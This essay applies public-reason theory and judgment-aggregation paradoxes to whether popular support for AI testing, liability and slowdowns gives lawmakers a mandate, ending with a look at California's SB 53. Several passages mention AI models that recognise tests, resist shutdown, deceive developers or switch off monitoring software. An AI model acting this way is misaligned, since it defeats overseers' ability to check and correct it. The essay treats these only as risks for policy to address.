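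Rawls also warns that agreement on principles is "worthless" unless people agree on how to assess evidence. For basic political questions, he would limit public argument to common sense and uncontroversial science. Forecasts of losing control of AI are controversial, so a ban based on them would fail this standard if the standard applied to ordinary policy. Testing is easier to justify, because people can support it on the modest ground that nobody yet knows what a new model can do. But they would still have to agree on what a good result proves. The parent may be satisfied when a model passes, while the programmer suspects that it behaved well because it recognized the test.

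Rawls argues that a modus vivendi can deepen with time, because most people's moral outlooks are loose enough for them to come to value an arrangement for what it achieves and adjust their other beliefs later. People first accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war, and religions that had once rejected it came to defend it. Supporters of AI testing might also come to value it as an independent check on the companies, whatever their original reasons. But the process Rawls described takes generations, which is too slow to address Amodei's worries about the next six to twelve months.

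### Consensus and convergence

Other philosophers have continued Rawls's work by asking what kinds of reasons can justify forcing people to obey a law. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a general principle that covers most of their theories:

A coercive law *L* is publicly justified if and only if each citizen *i* has a sufficient reason *R*ᵢ to endorse *L*.

A reason is sufficient for a citizen if it has some real support and nothing else that she believes or values defeats it. The main dispute is over whether everyone must have the same sufficient reason for a rule.

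Most public-reason theorists, including Jonathan Quong, hold a *consensus* view, on which a law needs reasons that all citizens can share. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend a *convergence* view, on which each citizen may have a different sufficient reason for the law. Vallier's *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (2010) argues that these reasons should include those from a person's wider religious or philosophical outlook. Billingham's *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* also defends convergence but acknowledges that it is a minority position. Badano and Bonotti's *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (2020) defends a middle view, on which citizens may have different reasons, provided that everyone can assess them by common standards.

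An earlier edition of the encyclopedia's entry compares convergence to barter. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, both have a reason to trade, even if one wants the bananas for a religious ritual that means nothing to the other. The comparison makes convergence look easier than it is, because a trade binds only the people who agreed to it, while a law also binds people who would have refused.

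Much of this debate has been about religion, particularly whether citizens may support a law because of their faith. In a passage reprinted by The Immanent Frame, a blog on religion and public life, Gaus and Vallier write that public justification depends on whether a reason falls within the range of reasonable disagreement and how it combines with other people's reasons, not on whether it is religious or secular, public or private. If they are right, nobody has to sort fears about AI into respectable and unrespectable kinds before counting them.

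These theorists ask what citizens would have reason to endorse if they were better informed and reasoned more carefully, because otherwise one stubborn or confused person could block any law. So neither the 86 percent support for independent safety standards nor the 9 percent opposition settles whether the standards are publicly justified. A mandate is a different kind of authority because it depends on what the public has actually endorsed and doesn't require unanimity. The only part of these theories that carries over to a mandate is their answer to the narrower question of whether reasons that not everyone shares can count.

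### The parent, the unionist and the programmer

A consensus theorist would look for a reason that all three supporters can share for backing the testing law. A plausible one is that companies should not expose people to serious dangers without first checking for those dangers. The parent, the unionist and the programmer can all accept this, as can people with no fears in common. Large majorities in the 2025 Maryland survey were also convinced that preventing harm from AI is better than reacting to it afterwards.

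A testing requirement can therefore meet the consensus standard fairly easily, but only with a general reason. A duty to check for serious dangers doesn't settle which dangers evaluators should look for, and the three supporters would give different answers. The general reason also leaves out the unionist's own, which is that the law benefits his members. Others can't share that reason, though they could share his view if he argued that fairness to workers requires slower automation.

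On the convergence view, the three can keep their own reasons, but each reason has to be a good one for supporting this law. Suppose the evaluators test only whether a model helps to make biological weapons or resists shutdown. They won't notice if it gives teenagers dangerous advice, so a better-informed parent would realize that the law doesn't address her worry. The law does even less for the unionist, because a model can pass every safety test and still replace his members, after a delay of a few months at most. Both may have other reasons to support the law, since most supporters of safety standards have some concern about human survival. But whether their original reasons count depends on what the tests cover, which poll questions seldom specify.

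Convergence also allows more objections, because citizens who can support a law for private reasons can reject it for private reasons too, and a single undefeated objection is enough to block it. This standard might leave almost no law justified, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the empty set objection. Billingham, in *Convergence Liberalism and the Problem of Disagreement Concerning Public Justification*, adds that people will disagree about which laws meet the standard. He argues that convergence theorists can't deal with this disagreement consistently with their own principles without leaving few laws justified, if any.

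Gaus replied that people should compare a proposed rule with having no rule, and not with their ideal. Many would accept a rule that they consider second best if the alternative was nothing. His reply is easiest to see with rankings. Suppose four people rank testing, a general slowdown in AI development and no rule as follows:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
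| Parent | Testing | Slowdown | No rule |
| Trade unionist | Slowdown | Testing | No rule |
| Programmer | Slowdown | Testing | No rule |
| Startup founder | Testing | No rule | Slowdown |

All four prefer testing to no rule, so testing is justified to each of them, although two would rather have a slowdown. The slowdown is not justified to the founder, who would rather have no rule. If a fifth person prefers no rule to testing, and would still do so with better information, testing is not justified to everyone either.

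Such people exist. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 8 percent of likely voters chose no regulation over mandatory standards. Some might change their minds if they knew more, but it is hard to believe that all would. Convergence therefore seems too strict a condition for any real government to apply to every law. This problem doesn't affect the fourth premise, because a majority can give a mandate without persuading the last 8 percent. The premise requires only the weaker claim that people with different good reasons can belong to the same majority.

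Quong objects to convergence on grounds of sincerity. If unshared reasons count, citizens can offer each other reasons they don't themselves believe. The programmer could tell the unionist that testing will save jobs while privately thinking it won't. But she could also honestly tell him that her own reason is different and that she thinks he has a reason of his own. Whether officials owe voters the same openness is a further question, and the answer affects how much the voters' support is worth.

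### An agreement between researchers

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They were concerned about a division between researchers working on existing problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those working on the dangers of much more capable future systems. They thought that people exaggerated the division but that it could still do harm, because policymakers might begin to treat a quarreling field as a set of interest groups.

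Three earlier cases show that unity can help experts influence policy, though they can't show how often it does. In 2003, a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of nanotechnology, and researchers in the field missed a chance to promote responsible development together. Biotechnology researchers did better in 1975, when they met at the Asilomar conference to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Their openness may have stimulated public interest and better-informed debate among policymakers. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete policy goals they agreed on, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

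Stix and Maas proposed that researchers set aside their theoretical disagreements when they are unlikely to resolve them soon and share an urgent practical problem. They suggested several joint projects:

- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
- international limits on military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation made with AI
- protection of citizens from hidden manipulation and control

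In the last project, for example, researchers concerned with the near term and those concerned with the long term could support the same transparency rule for different reasons. The first group might want to stop companies from using surveillance to steer people's behavior. The second might fear that one generation or group could use AI to impose its values on all later ones.

Stix and Maas acknowledged drawbacks to their proposal. People who skip the discussion of reasons don't know how far their agreement extends, and it may break down over the next question. A group that settles early on one policy may never have the discussion that would have led it to a better one. Someone who thinks that AI problems aren't urgent, or that the researchers could resolve their disagreement, has little reason to accept the proposal.

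They thought the worst outcome would be an agreement on vague principles that discouraged discussion without producing a policy. They preferred a certification scheme that lists its safety tests to a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development. A testing law resembles the certification scheme, while the popular idea of keeping AI under human control is closer to the statement.

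Their proposal was for experts, and it doesn't transfer easily to voters. Researchers can read each other's work, find out why the other side wants a rule and renegotiate when circumstances change. The millions of people who support AI testing haven't negotiated anything. Judges leave their theories out of an opinion on purpose, but most voters don't know other supporters' reasons. The voters' support is a coincidence of opinions more than an agreement in Sunstein's sense. Legislators could make such an agreement. Trahan and Obernolte, from opposite parties, could agree on a bill without agreeing on why it matters, and voters could then approve or reject what they had done.

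The division that Stix and Maas described has also become less clear since 2021. A dangerous loss of control is no longer only a long-term concern when the head of a leading AI company expects it to become possible within a year. Many voters also have both kinds of worry, so a rule that addresses both is easier to defend to them.

### When one side gets what it wanted

The main objection to relying on people who support a rule for different reasons is that some may stop supporting it once their own concerns are met. Suppose Congress passes a separate law on children's chatbots and guarantees an income to workers who lose their jobs to AI. The parent and the unionist now have what they wanted. A year later, evaluators find that a new model resists shutdown, and the government wants much stricter and more expensive tests. Only the programmer still has a strong reason to support them.

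Conversely, if years of tests showed that people could reliably control AI models, the programmer might want to relax the rules, while the unionist might want to keep them because they slow automation. The law could then survive without serving its original purpose.

Quinnipiac's September figures give a rough idea of how much support the standards could lose. If only supporters with some concern about human survival stayed, support would still be at least 59 percent. If a burdensome change kept only those who were very concerned, it would fall to 38 percent at most. These estimates may be too high, since concerned people may support the standards for other reasons.

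This danger affects how long a mandate lasts more than whether there was one. If the public endorsed a testing law, officials had authority to pass it, and they don't have to repeal it as soon as one group loses interest. Laws often outlast some of the reasons for them. During the First World War, part of the case for banning alcohol in the United States was that brewers and distillers used grain needed for food. The war ended before national Prohibition took effect in 1920, yet the ban lasted until 1933. By then it had also lost supporters who had other reasons for backing it. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who didn't drink and had given money to the campaign for Prohibition, had called for its repeal because he thought it had encouraged crime and disrespect for the law.

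Defenders of the premise can also reply that most legislation rests on mixed motives. Upton Sinclair wrote his 1906 novel *The Jungle* to expose how Chicago's meatpackers treated their workers. Readers were more disturbed by what the packers put in the sausages, and Congress passed a meat inspection law the same year. Large meatpackers had their own reason to want inspection, because a government stamp could reassure foreign buyers. If a law's supporters had to share a reason for it, Congress would have had no authority to pass this law or many others.

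Meat inspection has lasted because the same inspections still serve both consumers, who want safe food, and exporters, who want the inspection stamp. A testing law would be more durable if it also served different groups, with evaluators looking for harm to children as well as for signs that people could lose control of a model. The parent would then have a lasting reason to support it. The unionist would still gain little, so to keep his support, officials would probably have to offer him something else, such as help for workers who lose their jobs.

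However, the reply doesn't show that voters endorse the purposes of the people who write their laws. Americans who wanted clean meat did not authorize Sinclair's socialism. People who want testing for different reasons can together authorize a testing law, so the fourth premise is sound for a particular measure. But a legislator who also wants to limit the speed of AI development can't count the parent's support for testing as support for that limit. Nor can she assume that most supporters of testing share any one reason for it, because a majority can support a law even if no single reason for it convinces a majority.

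## When a majority backs a rule but no reason for it has a majority

Suppose everyone in a country wants companies to test powerful AI models before release, but for different reasons. A third want testing to protect jobs, since tests would slow automation. Another third want it to protect children from harmful chatbots, and the rest want it to prevent loss of control of AI. Each group rejects the other two reasons. The people worried about jobs, for example, think that protecting children is up to parents and that runaway AI is science fiction.

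| Bloc | Accepts jobs as a reason | Accepts children as a reason | Accepts loss of control as a reason | Wants testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (one third) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Children (one third) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control (one third) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole public | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

If the country votes on testing, the rule passes unanimously. But if it votes on the reasons first and acts only on those that win a majority, each reason loses by two to one, and the country rejects a rule that every citizen wants.

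Each person in the example reasons sensibly, accepting one reason for testing and supporting testing because of it. The conflict appears only when someone adds up the answers. This conflict challenges the argument's fourth premise, that supporters of a measure need not share the policymaker's ground. An official who wants to prevent loss of control can truthfully say that the whole public backs her rule, but an opponent can reply, just as truthfully, that two-thirds of the public reject her reason for it.

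### The doctrinal paradox

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *The Many as One* (2004) illustrates it with a contract lawsuit. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that there was a breach. Two of the three judges accept each point, so a court that votes point by point will hold the defendant liable. But only one judge thinks he is liable, so a vote on the outcome clears him. Kornhauser and Sager called this the *doctrinal paradox*, because legal doctrine determines which points decide the case.

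In the contract case, both points must hold, so each can have a majority while the outcome doesn't. For AI testing, a single good reason is enough, so a majority can support it even when no reason for it has a majority. Kornhauser and Sager also give an example of this kind, about a proposal to ease restrictions on abortion. One third of a community supports it for gender equality, another third supports it for personal autonomy, and the rest oppose it. The proposal therefore has two-thirds support, although only one third accepts each reason for it.

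The vote on a proposal and the votes on the reasons for it can differ as much as they do in the AI example. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these points, so every point has a two-to-one majority, yet all three oppose buying the guard.

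### List and Pettit's theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit wanted to know whether a better procedure than majority voting could avoid such conflicts. They considered any procedure that starts with each person's yes-or-no judgments on a set of connected statements and produces a set of judgments for the group. They set three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
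- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on people's judgments of that statement, and the same rule applies to every statement.

The group's judgments must also be rational, which means complete (the group accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts). List and Pettit proved that no procedure meets all these requirements. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate statements and the claim that both are true.

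A committee of three is enough to show why. Suppose a testing law makes sense only if AI models are dangerous and tests would detect the danger. Ana accepts both statements, Ben accepts only that models are dangerous, and Chloe accepts only that tests would detect the danger. Three statements now have exactly two supporters each:

1. Models are dangerous.
2. Tests would detect the danger.
3. Statements 1 and 2 are not both true.

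Because these statements have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the committee to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of statement 3, which is that statements 1 and 2 are both true. It must then accept statement 1, but it accepted none of the three. The proof for larger groups is similar.

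Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds doesn't solve the problem, because a two-thirds rule also satisfies the three conditions. A group has to give something up. It can let a chair decide, which violates anonymity, or vote on the reasons and deduce the outcome from them, which violates systematicity. List and Pettit also discuss two solutions that are more useful for thinking about public opinion.

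One way to avoid inconsistent majority judgments is for people's views to line up, meaning that everyone can be arranged in a row so that, for each statement, all who accept it stand on one side and all who reject it stand on the other. With an odd number of people, majority voting then always gives consistent results, because the group's judgments are those of the person in the middle. The three blocs can't be arranged this way, because whichever bloc stands in the middle accepts a reason that the blocs on both sides reject.

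Views about AI could avoid this paradox if people differed mainly in how worried they were overall. Suppose the most worried 70 percent of the public accept protecting jobs as a reason for testing, the most worried 60 percent also accept protecting children, and the most worried 40 percent accept preventing loss of control as well. Testing then has 70 percent support and two of the reasons for it have majorities, so the majority's judgments are consistent. But the official who wants to prevent loss of control still lacks a majority for her reason.

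The other solution is to give up completeness, so that the group takes a position only when enough people agree. List and Pettit report that if there are *k* statements, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. The three-bloc example has four statements (the three reasons and the measure), so agreement must exceed 75 percent. Testing has 100 percent support, so the public endorses it. Only 67 percent reject each reason and far fewer accept it, so the public takes no position on any of the reasons. List and Pettit warn that most groups couldn't get much done this way, because they would leave too many questions open. But a legislature passing a single law can leave the reasons open, as long as it settles what the law requires.

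### How divided the public really is

The three blocs are far more divided than the American public, in which many people have several worries about AI at once. A group can't be in the three-bloc situation if its members accept, on average, more than 1.5 of the three possible reasons. The shares of people who accept each reason add up to that average, so if it is above 1.5, at least one reason has a majority. In the example, the average is 1 because everyone accepts exactly one reason.

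Whether a majority fears catastrophe depends on how strongly the pollster words the risk. Most voters accepted the AI Policy Institute's statement that losing control of AI is a serious risk, but only about a quarter of respondents in Jain's poll thought human extinction was likely. A legislator who wants testing therefore probably has most of the public with her if her reason is that losing control is a serious risk, but probably not if her reason is that extinction is likely. Neither poll asked about reasons for testing, so this evidence is indirect.

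### Voting on the rule or on its reasons

Some group decisions shouldn't depend on reasons. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Jane prefers it because it is close, though she thinks the rib restaurant has better food. Lisa prefers the rib restaurant for its food. Two of the three want to go to the bistro, so they should go there. Counting their choices treats them as equals and gives more of them what they want. Voting on reasons would send them to the rib restaurant, because two of them care most about food quality and two think the rib restaurant has better food.

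Support for AI testing comes partly from people's interests. A worker who wants to keep his job has an interest in the rule, and he doesn't have to persuade anyone that it's the right interest to have. But people also make factual and moral judgments about testing, which can be wrong. When support rests on those judgments, it is less obvious that the reasons for it don't matter.

Pettit thinks a group should decide based on the reasons it accepts. As Kornhauser and Sager explain his view, a group may impose something on its members only if it has committed itself to principles that require it and members had a fair chance to contest those principles. In the three-bloc country, if a company asked why it had to delay a model, the government could offer three reasons, but most citizens would reject each one. The company would therefore have no single public reason to argue against. Relying on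 reasons also helps a group stay consistent. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. If it ignores its earlier votes, its program may be inconsistent.

Kornhauser and Sager reply that this demand for consistency would extend well beyond a single bill. A legislature could vote on the reasons for every bill and still pass one law because AI models are dangerous and another because they aren't. To justify its laws by their reasons, it would have to keep those reasons consistent across all its laws, and arguably across those of later legislatures, which no real legislature does.

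They also argue that people may be surer of a conclusion than of any principle behind it. In the abortion example, supporters of the change might call themselves the party of choice, rather than the party of equality or of autonomy. Their shared judgment that the existing law is unjust would then be the community's reason for changing it. The same may well be true of AI testing. Many people are probably surer that someone should check a powerful model before its release than of which danger the check will find.

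Deciding what counts as one reason is also difficult. If the ballot in the three-bloc country combined jobs and children into "protecting families", that reason would win with 67 percent, and the country would adopt testing. If the ballot offered only "preventing serious harm", everyone might vote for it. Whoever writes the list of reasons can therefore change the result even when the public's views stay the same. A vote on the measure itself is harder to manipulate in this way, though the wording of the measure still matters.

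Voting on the reasons for a rule isn't reliably more accurate than voting on the rule itself. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a panel deciding whether to cut car emissions drastically. The cuts make sense only if severe warming is coming and new technology won't prevent it. Voting on those two points separately may be more or less likely to give the right answer than voting directly on the cuts, depending on how confident the panel's members are about each point.

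The best method therefore depends on the institution:

- **Legislatures** should usually vote on the measure. Their rules let members amend, combine and reorder proposals freely, so nothing ensures that they ever vote on a bill's reasons. Legislators also represent other people. Kornhauser and Sager point out that two-thirds of the public might support a law for the same reason while their representatives disagree about the reasons. A legislature that voted on reasons would then defeat a law that the public wanted on common grounds.
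- **Courts** have more cause to vote on reasons, because doctrine tells them which issues matter and later courts rely on their answers. But a fixed rule might still be a mistake. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that judges who face the paradox discuss it openly and hold a "metavote" on which method to use. They would consider, for example, how serious the consequences are and whether the reasons matter more than the outcome.
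- **Agencies** that must explain their rules should usually decide by reasons. List and Pettit include public bodies with specific briefs among the groups that need their premises and decisions to fit together.

Suppose Congress told a three-member commission to require whatever tests were necessary to prevent catastrophic harm. If one commissioner voted for a test because they thought it would save jobs, and another because they thought it would protect children from bad advice, the test would pass. But the commission couldn't honestly justify it as necessary to prevent catastrophic harm, as the law requires, and a US court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency's explanation is inadequate. The two commissioners should consider only whether the test would help prevent a catastrophe, and vote no if they think it wouldn't. A member of Congress could properly have voted for the same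 test for either commissioner's reason.

### Adding up separate polls

Similar problems arise when advocates combine several popular measures into one program. If polls find 70 percent support for testing, for liability and for whistleblower protection, support for all three together could be as low as 10 percent. The 30 percent who don't support a measure could be different people for each one, and together they would make up 90 percent of the public.

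In general, if *n* measures have support *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, then

share supporting all of them ≥ *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ − (*n* − 1) × 100%,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. This extends the earlier overlap formula for two views, and the upper limit is still the support for the least popular part.

| Package | Support for each part | Support all parts, at least | If answers are unrelated | At most |
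|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three measures (hypothetical) | 70%, 70%, 70% | 10% | 34% | 70% |
| Safety tests, cybersecurity rules, whistleblower protection (AI Policy Institute) | 71%, 70%, 69% | 10% | 34% | 69% |
| Three statements on human control (AI Policy Institute) | 86%, 84%, 82% | 52% | 59% | 82% |
| Five measures (hypothetical) | 80% each | 0% | 33% | 80% |

The AI Policy Institute's three statements about human control pass this test. The shares of respondents who didn't agree with each were 14, 16 and 18 percent. Even if these were all different people, they would make up only 48 percent of the sample, so at least 52 percent agreed with all three. That is a narrow majority before allowing for sampling error, but the true figure is probably higher.

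The AI Policy Institute asked separately about three more specific measures: requiring companies to test powerful models, requiring them to protect those models against theft by foreign governments, and protecting employees who report safety risks. The results are compatible with anything from 10 to 69 percent of respondents supporting all three, so they don't guarantee that a majority does. The institute's report says that "the same majority" prefers binding oversight across the survey. This may well be roughly true, since people who favor one kind of regulation tend to favor others, but separate percentages can't establish it.

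The more measures a program has, the more support they need to guarantee that the same majority backs all of them. Three measures must average more than 83 percent support, and five must average more than 90 percent. Amodei's outline for legislation has five elements. If each had 80 percent support, it would be possible for nobody to support all five.

The share of people who support every part of a package can differ from the share who support the package as a whole. Someone who dislikes a bill's whistleblower rules might still vote for the bill because the alternative is no bill. Someone else might like each rule separately but think that together they would be too much for small companies. To find out whether the public supports a package, pollsters have to describe it and ask about it as a whole.

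### The program that nobody chose

Voting on each part separately can even produce a program that no voter wanted. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that when people vote on three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for. One of their examples has thirteen voters. Here it is with AI policies in place of the original offices:

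| Slow development | Require testing | Make companies liable | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 |
| No | No | Yes | 3 |
| No | No | No | 1 |

The slowdown loses by seven votes to six, while testing and liability each win by seven to six. The result is testing and liability without a slowdown, the only one of the eight combinations that nobody voted for. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) showed that the combinations closest to the winner can also receive no votes.

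Something like this has happened in real votes. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when California voted on 28 statewide propositions. Three of the propositions were on borrowing money for environmental projects, which allowed eight combinations of yes and no. The county approved two and rejected one, a result that fewer than 6 percent of voters had chosen. Twenty-six percent had voted for all three and 25 percent against all three. Across all 28 propositions, not one voter had chosen the combination that won in the county, but that is less surprising because there were more than 268 million possible combinations.

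Legislatures can do the same. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget with Democratic votes alone, while the North American Free Trade Agreement passed with heavy reliance on Republicans. Only 18 percent of members voted for both, so Clinton's economic program as a whole lacked majority support even though each part had passed. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) showed that when people vote strategically on one issue after another, changing the order of the issues cannot completely rule out such paradoxes.

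A program that nobody chose can still be a reasonable compromise. Brams and colleagues proved that the winning combination is also the one that agrees most with voters' answers overall. In the example, the thirteen voters gave 39 answers, and the winning combination matches 21 of them, more than any other. They also note that we can infer little from a voter's favorite combination about how that voter ranks the rest. An advocate could therefore defend a program made of popular parts as the best fit to public opinion. But she couldn't say that a majority had asked for that program unless someone had asked them about all of it together.

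### What the majority has authorized

Despite the paradox, the fourth premise still holds for the measure itself. If the three-bloc country votes for testing, its officials may require the tests in the public's name. But the vote doesn't authorize anyone to say that the public adopted testing to prevent loss of control, or to save jobs, because two-thirds of the public rejects each of those reasons.

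This applies even if the bill states a reason. Congress often begins a law with findings about the problem it is meant to solve, but members vote on the bill as a whole. If a testing bill opened with a finding that AI could escape human control, a member who cared only about children's safety might vote for it despite the finding. Similarly, a poll that found 70 percent support for the bill wouldn't show that 70 percent accepted the finding. Pollsters would need to ask about that separately.

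The legislator who wrote the law can still give her own reason and try to persuade people of it. She might say that she wrote the law because she fears that humans will lose control of AI, and that the public supported the law for other reasons. An opponent who says the public "really" wanted to protect jobs also needs evidence that a majority held that reason.

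## Whether the rule people endorse is the rule that gets written

The argument's fifth premise is that the rule officials write is the rule the public endorsed. A pollster can ask about testing AI models in one sentence, but a legislator who writes a testing law has to decide which models it covers, what the tests look for and what happens when a model fails. *Specification* means turning a general measure into a rule with thresholds, tests, duties and penalties.

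The rule people endorse is almost never exactly the rule that gets written, because poll respondents don't choose limits on computing power or deadlines in days. Most such details don't affect a mandate. If a law gives companies fifteen days to report an accident, people who would have chosen ten have no reason to feel cheated. But some details determine whom the law protects, such as whether the tests cover the kind of chatbot advice that worried the parent in the earlier example. The premise is more plausible if it means only that most supporters would recognize the finished rule as a version of what they wanted.

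### Four tests with one name

"Testing" can refer to at least four procedures, which differ in almost everything a statute has to settle.

| Ground | What testers examine | Whom the test covers | What failure can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Whether a tool rejects some groups more often than others | Employers, banks and others who use AI to make decisions about people | Changes to the tool, or a discrimination suit |
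| Harm to children | How a chatbot answers a troubled or very young user | Makers of chatbots and companion apps, large or small | Age limits, a redesign or damages |
| Help with bioweapons | Whether a model gives a beginner help that a search engine wouldn't | Developers of the most capable models | Blocked answers, vetted customers or a delayed release |
| Loss of control | Whether a model deceives its developers or evades their monitoring | The same developers, even while only their own staff use the model | Closer monitoring, retraining or an end to internal use |

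A bias test for a hiring tool compares the rates at which it selects different groups. If the tool selects 30 percent of the men who apply and 21 percent of the women, the ratio is 21/30, or 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City requires employers who screen applicants with such software to publish ratios like these from a yearly independent audit. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

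To check whether an AI product is safe for children, testers have to imitate them. They may pose as a lonely or suicidal teenager for hours, since a safeguard that works on the first message can fail on the two hundredth. The product is often an app built on a model rented from a larger company, and a law that covers only the developers of the largest models would not cover the app's maker.

To test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, researchers can give the same tasks to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one with only a search engine. They compare the groups' results because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger.

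A test for loss of control puts the model in a simulated job and gives it a chance to misbehave, for example by switching off the software that monitors it. The usual wording in polls is testing "before release", but a test just before release may come too late, because a model that could escape its developer's control might do so while only the company's staff were using it.

Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a system would pass the others. A frontier model can help someone grow a pathogen even if it treats every job applicant fairly, and a small hiring program with no information about virology can still reject older applicants unfairly.

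A poll shows support only for the kind of test that respondents read about. A legislator writing a law about bioweapons and loss of control can cite Verasight's question on the most powerful systems, but not the Maryland survey, which asked about programs that make decisions about people.

### Liability for harms that no company could pay for

When a product causes an ordinary injury, liability works through compensation. A family sues the company, shows that its product caused the harm and that the company is legally responsible, and collects damages. The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to be careful. A law could help these families by making it easier to prove what caused the harm, or by giving them access to the chatbot's records.

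Liability works only if the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $500 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution saves society an expected $1 billion ($1 trillion × 0.001), so it is worth the cost. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected saving is only $100 million ($100 billion × 0.001), and it has a financial reason to skip the precaution. A company with assets *W* that causes a harm *H* pays at most the smaller of *W* and *H*, and it pays nothing if the harm is human extinction, because nobody will be left to sue.

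Legislators who want liability to prevent catastrophes therefore need other tools. They can require insurance, or make the whole industry share the cost, as US law has done with nuclear power since 1957. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that nearly became much worse, so that companies pay for the risk while they can still afford to. These measures would do little for a family whose son was harmed after taking a chatbot's advice, unless the same law also made ordinary claims easier.

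The Institute for Family Studies survey suggests that voters would want both kinds of law, but members of Congress have been drafting them separately. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers on the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risks.

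### When a slowdown would end

A slowdown meant to protect jobs would limit the use of AI at work. In 2023 California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Such a rule would help a truck driver like Ron Theusch while leaving AI companies free to train any model they liked. It could end once drivers had had time to retrain or retire, or once the government had guaranteed their incomes, but it would have no natural end if its purpose were to keep people in those jobs permanently.

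A slowdown meant to give safety research time would limit the training of more capable models. Existing models could keep spreading through offices and warehouses, and jobs could keep disappearing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. A statement it organized in 2025 called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's June survey had a similar end point.

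The two kinds of slowdown could end at different times. Suppose researchers learn to control advanced models within two years, while unemployment is still rising. The safety pause would then end, and companies would release models that can do even more people's work. Someone who supported the pause to protect jobs would lose it when they needed it most. If instead the labor market adjusted quickly but control remained unsolved, someone worried only about jobs would have no reason to continue the pause.

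### What California enacted

California has the oldest US law on frontier AI safety. In 2024, rival pollsters got opposite results on an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The legislature then passed a milder one, SB 53, which has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

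- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes most of what the public worries about. Theft includes fraud, so the definition would cover an AI agent that swindled people out of $2 billion in one incident, but not one that emptied a pensioner's savings. Talking a teenager into suicide is not on the list, and even sixty such deaths in separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident. The definition also excludes bias and job losses. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government too, which matters to people whose main fear is military AI.

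SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, and every three months or so they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. The duty to report on internal use goes further than testing before release, and was included because of the danger of losing control of a model.

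In other ways the law does much less than the public supports. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. Each company therefore sets its own standards. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, misleads the public or fails to publish or report what it must. For the smallest company in the upper tier, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company that kept to its framework and still caused a disaster would owe nothing under SB 53, though victims could sue under other laws.

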